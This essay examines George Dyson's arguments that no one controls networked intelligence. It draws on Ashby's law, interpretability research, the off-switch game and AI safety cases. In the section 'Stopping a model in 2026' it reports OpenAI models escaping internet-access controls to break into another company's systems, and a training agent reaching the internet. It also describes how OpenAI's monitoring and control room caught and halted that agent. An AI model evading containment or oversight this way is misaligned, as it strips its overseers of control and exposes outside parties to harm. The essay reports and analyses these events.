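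Training a model on text fits Dyson's argument well. Millions of people wrote the text, hardly any of them meant to help build a machine, and what the model learned from them is stored in its connections. In 2012 Dyson told Kelly that the statistical approach was already having some success with translation and face recognition. The remark he heard at Google about books for an AI to read now sounds like a plain description of training data.

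Continuous quantities, on the other hand, matter very little. Language models run on digital chips, and engineers often round each weight to one of only sixteen levels, with a shared scaling factor for each group of weights. The models still work nearly as well. Neural networks can also run on analog hardware. Mythic's *Analog Computing*, a chip company's account of its product, describes storing weights as adjustable resistors, feeding in the inputs as voltages and reading the results as currents, so that the resistors perform the multiplication. But the network computes roughly the same thing on either kind of hardware, as Hillis would have expected.

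Today's models also count against Dyson's claim about determinism. A language model usually picks its next word partly at random, using numbers that normally come from a deterministic program. Given the same numbers and the same order of arithmetic, the model will produce the same answer every time, even though its random choices make it look like the error-prone machine Dyson had in mind. So if a language model thinks, a deterministic machine thinks. Dyson could reply that it doesn't think "in the sense that we think", but then it is hard to see what achievement would ever count as thinking.

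The biggest mismatch between today's models and Dyson's argument is the role of design. A company chooses the model's architecture, selects the text and sets the goals of training. More importantly, training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the whole network's final prediction. Engineers supplied this process, which the Internet lacks and which was missing from Dyson's account of how a network might come to think. Language models are good evidence that people can build intelligence without programming it explicitly, but poor evidence that it forms when nobody is trying to produce it.

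In Altena's *The Dark Digital Universe*, a 2012 interview, Dyson said that machine consciousness would arise from what computers do in their spare time, "not from something we programmed". Consciousness aside, today's models got their abilities through long, expensive training runs, not in computers' spare time.

### Is a trained network formal code?

Dyson returned to the subject in Nathans & Roncast's *Sorry, Alan*, a podcast about Turing released in December 2023. He said that Turing, if he were alive, would tell people they were "nuts" to expect real AI from "these defined formal codes", because it would come from somewhere else. Dyson was guessing at Turing's opinion, but he clearly shared it, and added that "we haven't at all got there yet". He did not mention language models, and he doesn't seem to have published a judgement on them since.

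In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By Dyson's broad definition of intelligence, it is hard to deny that Claude is intelligent.

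Whether this refutes his remark depends on what counts as formal code. A model consists of a program and a file of numbers, both finite and exact, and a digital computer carries out every step. Anyone with enough time could do the arithmetic on paper. If that makes a model formal code, Dyson was wrong, because real AI did come from formal code.

But Dyson said "defined" formal codes. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and it would still run with random weights, though it would produce gibberish. So the model's abilities lie almost entirely in the weights, which no programmer defined. Read this way, the remark was right, but it was no longer much of a warning, because by 2023 the leading AI companies had already committed to learned networks.

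Dyson's earlier writing is divided on whether a digital computer can run an analog intelligence. In 2015 he allowed that a thinking machine might be analog at a higher level while running on digital parts, which describes a language model fairly well. In *The Third Law*, however, he set most neural networks aside as mere "simulations" on digital computers. He put his hopes in chips that would themselves be neural networks, and in the large networks that companies were already running. If he thought simulated networks would not be really intelligent, the models of 2026 show that he was wrong.

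Formal code also played a bigger part in the Riemann proof than Dyson's remark would suggest. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A learned network did much of the work of finding the proof, and a strictly logical program confirmed it. Dyson described something like this in his 2012 book, suggesting that intelligence may follow logic for a certain number of steps and use intuition to bridge the gaps.

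## Does anyone control the outcome?

Dyson thinks no one does. In *Childhood's End*, he writes that programmers once controlled the machines because they wrote the instructions. Then computers multiplied faster than people could write instructions for them, codes began to copy themselves, and machines began to supply instructions to other machines. By 2019, he thought, most people were following instructions from computers most of the time, and "no one is at the controls". In *The Third Law*, published six weeks later, he adds that people pay attention to the emergence of intelligence when they should worry about the emergence of control.

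Programmers have always had less control than the first stage of Dyson's history suggests. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay from the same year, discusses the warnings of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It points out that there is always a gap between what people can specify in advance and what a program does when it runs, as anyone who has debugged software knows.

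Dyson's best historical example is airline booking. In 1958 the United States was building SAGE, a network of radar stations and computers for spotting hostile aircraft. The network needed an up-to-date map of commercial flights. SAGE led to Sabre, the first system for reserving airline seats in real time. Dyson says that Sabre and its descendants began as a map of the available seats and came to control where airliners fly. He asks whether there is a control room somewhere with someone in it, and answers, "Maybe not."

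American Airlines controlled the outcome in Sabre's case. It owned the system and programmed it to list the airline's own flights ahead of its rivals' on travel agents' screens. Robert Crandall, the airline's president, told Congress that this advantage was the reason for building the system. US regulators banned the practice in 1984.

Dyson partly acknowledges that some people do have control. In *Childhood's End* he says we are fooling ourselves if we imagine that individuals behind the curtain are in control. But in the next sentence he says "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. He also describes how a few people and companies became some of the richest and most powerful anywhere, while governments fell behind.

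The two claims are compatible if the gatekeepers have power over other people but little control over where the whole system is going. The essay's title, which it shares with Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, hints at this reading. In the novel, alien Overlords run the Earth kindly and efficiently, but they turn out to serve something larger that they can't join or fully understand. Dyson compares the Overlords to the "Keepers of the Internet", though he doesn't mention that the Overlords are servants.

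### Steering, predicting and stopping

"No one controls it" could mean that no one steers the system, that no one can predict where it will go, or that no one can stop it. Dyson moves between these meanings, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

Facebook's experience shows that a company can steer a system without predicting the result well. In January 2018 the company changed its News Feed to favour posts that would start conversations among friends and relatives. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook's own researchers had found that the change rewarded angry posts, an outcome the company had not said it wanted. Facebook could have reversed the change at any time. At the Edge meeting, Dyson said that large analog control systems have no program where you can "change a bit here and get a different outcome". Facebook did more or less that, but it lacked a good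 forecast of the outcome.

Dyson made a more careful claim in an interview seven years earlier. Danaylov (2012), in *George Dyson on Turing's Cathedral*, quotes him as saying that there is no way to "completely govern" the digital universe, which will always be a wildness and never a national park. That is surely true, but people can have some control over a thing without governing it completely, as they do with a city. To show that nobody is in control, Dyson needs a reason why control must fail, and in *The Third Law* he offers three laws of artificial intelligence.

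### Ashby's law

Dyson's first law is that "any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls". He credits it to W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and cybernetician. Ashby's own law, the law of *requisite variety*, is more modest. It says that a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

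If a regulator has only four responses to eight possible disturbances, at least two different outcomes will remain, whichever responses it chooses. For example, a heater might have to keep a room at 20 degrees when a draught can cool the room by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, but the heater can warm it by only 0, 1, 2 or 3.

| Cooling by the draught | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
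| Warming by the heater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Final temperature | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Any one heater setting gives a different temperature for each draught, so a given temperature can result from at most four draughts, one for each setting. The eight draughts therefore produce at least two temperatures, however the heater is set. The draught has three bits of variety and the heater can remove two, which leaves one.

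The law measures the number of outcomes but not how bad they are. A sensible person would turn the heater up fully for every draught above 3 degrees, which gives temperatures of 19, 18, 17 and 16. This produces five outcomes instead of two, but the room is warmer.

This is much weaker than Dyson's version. A heater with eight settings would hold the room at exactly 20 degrees, yet be far simpler than the weather that causes the draughts. Control depends on the variety of the disturbances that affect the thing you care about, and most of a system's complexity may not affect that thing at all.

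A later theorem comes closer to Dyson's claim. In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant argued that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. But the model can be crude, because the same response can suit many states of the system.

Ashby's formula also applies only when no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. An off switch doesn't meet this condition, because cutting the power stops a machine whatever it is doing, so one response can deal with any number of disturbances. Ashby's law therefore does little to prevent people from switching off a complicated system, even though it is a serious obstacle to guiding one through every situation it might meet.

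### Von Neumann's suggestion

The second law is that a complex system is its own simplest description, so any attempt to describe its behaviour formally makes things more complicated. Dyson presents this as the defining characteristic of complex systems and attributes it to von Neumann.

Von Neumann put it more tentatively. In a 1948 lecture, he discussed how people see that two very different drawings are both triangles. He suggested that no verbal definition of visual likeness might ever be simpler than a diagram of the connections in the visual brain, but he said only that nobody could rule out that such an object was its own simplest description. In lectures at the University of Illinois the next year, he went further, saying that describing what a very complicated automaton can do is harder than building it. He offered no proof that this holds for brains or for anything like the Internet.

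Even if he was right, the law is about complete descriptions, and people who control things rarely use one. A sailor can hold a course without an equation for every wave. The file of a language model's weights is a complete description of the model, yet engineers can copy it perfectly and still not know whether the model will give dangerous advice. They need a short answer to that narrow question, and one may well exist even though the system is complex.

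### Can anyone understand an intelligent machine?

Dyson named his essay after his third law. He states it in two equivalent ways: any system simple enough to understand will be too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand.

Dyson gives no argument for his claim that any system complicated enough to be intelligent is too complicated to understand, and the claim fits badly with his own definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to search efficiently and select well, a good chess program of the 1990s had some. Its programmers understood how it searched and scored positions, though they couldn't foresee its moves and most of them couldn't beat it. Dyson could require a richer kind of intelligence, but then he would have to say how intelligent a system must be before people can no longer understand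 it.

Language models are a better test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a pattern of activity representing Texas that helped produce the answer "Austin". Replacing that pattern with the one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the model's computation.

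Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, tried to make models easier to understand by forcing most of the weights to zero during training, which left each unit with few connections. They could then trace small circuits, such as the one that closes quoted text in a program with the right kind of quotation mark. For a model of a given size, more zeros made it easier to understand but less capable. Larger models did better on both counts, though the team did not know how to scale the method to anything like a leading model.

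That looks like a trade-off that research can make less severe, rather than a law. For now, though, Dyson is right about the models people actually use, because nobody understands one well enough to predict everything it will do.

Dyson is also right about what he calls the loophole in his law, which is that people can build something without understanding it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it works until 1971. Language models are a much larger example. Our not understanding intelligence is therefore no reason to think machines can't outdo us.

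### Is provably good AI a myth?

Dyson argues that no amount of supervision by programmers and "their ethical advisers" can close the loophole. He concludes that "provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that our relationship with true AI will always be a matter of faith.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for nearly the opposite in the same collection, *Possible Minds*, and at length in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. He thinks researchers could prove such machines beneficial.

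A small result by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, shows the idea. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, and it doesn't know *U*. It can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as either alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Suppose there is a 60% chance the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting for the person to decide is worth 6, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. So the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot does better by acting at once if the person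 is wrong more than 40% of the time.

The proof holds whatever else happens inside the robot, provided that it really does choose in this way. The general answer to Dyson is that a person can prove one property of a system without understanding the rest of it. A mechanical governor that keeps a car below 30 miles an hour does so whoever is driving. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did something harder with small neural networks that advised drones how to avoid collisions, and whose weights nobody had written by hand. They proved that, for a stated range of distances, the networks would never rate staying on course as the best advice when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

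*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) generalised the approach. It calls for three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system stays within them. Nobody has to understand how the AI system itself works.

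Writing the proof may no longer be the hardest part. People can trust Claude's machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis without following how the model found it, but the hypothesis was already a precise mathematical statement. "Do no serious harm" would first have to be made precise, and so would a description of how the world will respond to what a model does. If that description is wrong, a proof based on it doesn't show what will happen in the world.

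No one has a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that developers still cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. So far, Dyson is right that no one can prove a whole AI system good, but calling such proof a "myth" goes further than the evidence. He was also wrong to leave nothing between proof and faith, which is where engineers mostly work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it is working towards structured arguments from evidence, like those other safety-critical industries use, but admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

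### Stopping a model in 2026

Even without a proof, people may be able to stop a system they don't understand. OpenAI faced this problem twice in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, some of its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the Internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited access to the Internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

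OpenAI set out its new precautions that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In the September incident, monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job, according to a Japanese newspaper report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

In 2019, Dyson asked whether there was a control room somewhere. OpenAI has since built a system it calls a control room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control room fails, the output stops too. This applies Ashby's exception, because the system stops output the same way whatever the model is doing.

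However, the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop. In September most of the delay came after the alarm, so a faster switch would have helped a good deal, but it would not have helped with an incident the monitors missed. Telling bad behaviour from good takes far more variety than halting everything, so Ashby's law does pose a problem here. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another, since people can't review everything the models do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

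OpenAI's switch also controls only OpenAI's own research jobs, whereas Dyson's claim is about the whole network. Some companies publish their models' weights, and they cannot switch off the copies that people download. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on tests of hacking skill as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

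Governments have wider reach, but they disagree about whether to use it. OpenAI says it will press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. In the same week, President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI's dangers. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

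Control inside one company therefore narrows Dyson's claim but doesn't refute it. Every machine on the network has an owner and a power supply, and a determined government can shut down a large part of the network, as Egypt did in 2011 when it cut nearly the entire country off the Internet for about five days. But nobody can shut down the whole network alone, and the many people who could each stop a part of it have so far not agreed to act together. This is a serious but familiar political problem, and it would exist even if everyone understood the machines perfectly.

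### What Dyson fears

Dyson believes in AI but doesn't trust it, and at the Edge meeting he called himself "more suspicious than Norbert Wiener". Dyson said Wiener had warned that handing this technology over to the corporations would mean trouble. Dyson presumably thinks the trouble is worse, because he doubts that the corporations are in control either.

Dyson also worries about what happens to people, and has asked whether machines that think might lead to "people who don't". In Christopher Michel's undated profile, *George Dyson*, he is less concerned with apocalyptic fears than with "Good AI", which works so well that people might gradually hand over their judgement, critical thinking and even curiosity to systems designed to help them. This is close to Butler's fear in 1863 that people would come to depend on machines too much to give them up, and it could happen without the machines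 having any intentions.

There is some evidence for the loss Dyson fears. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom used GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better on the practice problems, but in an exam without it they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. One experiment in one subject can't settle what happens to a whole society over decades, but this one suggests that the loss depends on how people design the tool.

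Dyson offers almost no policy. He tells readers to worry less about intelligence and more about "self-reproduction, communication, and control", and to watch what happens as these powers escape from the few companies that first harnessed them, but he proposes no law, test or institution. In *Childhood's End*, analog computing is what escapes control, although one commentator whom Edge quotes thought the essay recommended it as the cure for runaway algorithms.

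In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the critic Evgeny Morozov objects to writers who treat "the Internet" as a single thing with a nature of its own, because this makes the choices of companies and governments look like facts about technology. His objection also applies to Dyson, who writes of analog computing that "its nature is to assume control". If that were so, there would be little point in telling anyone what to do about it. But American Airlines chose which flights to list first, and regulators were able to stop it without a theory of complex systems.
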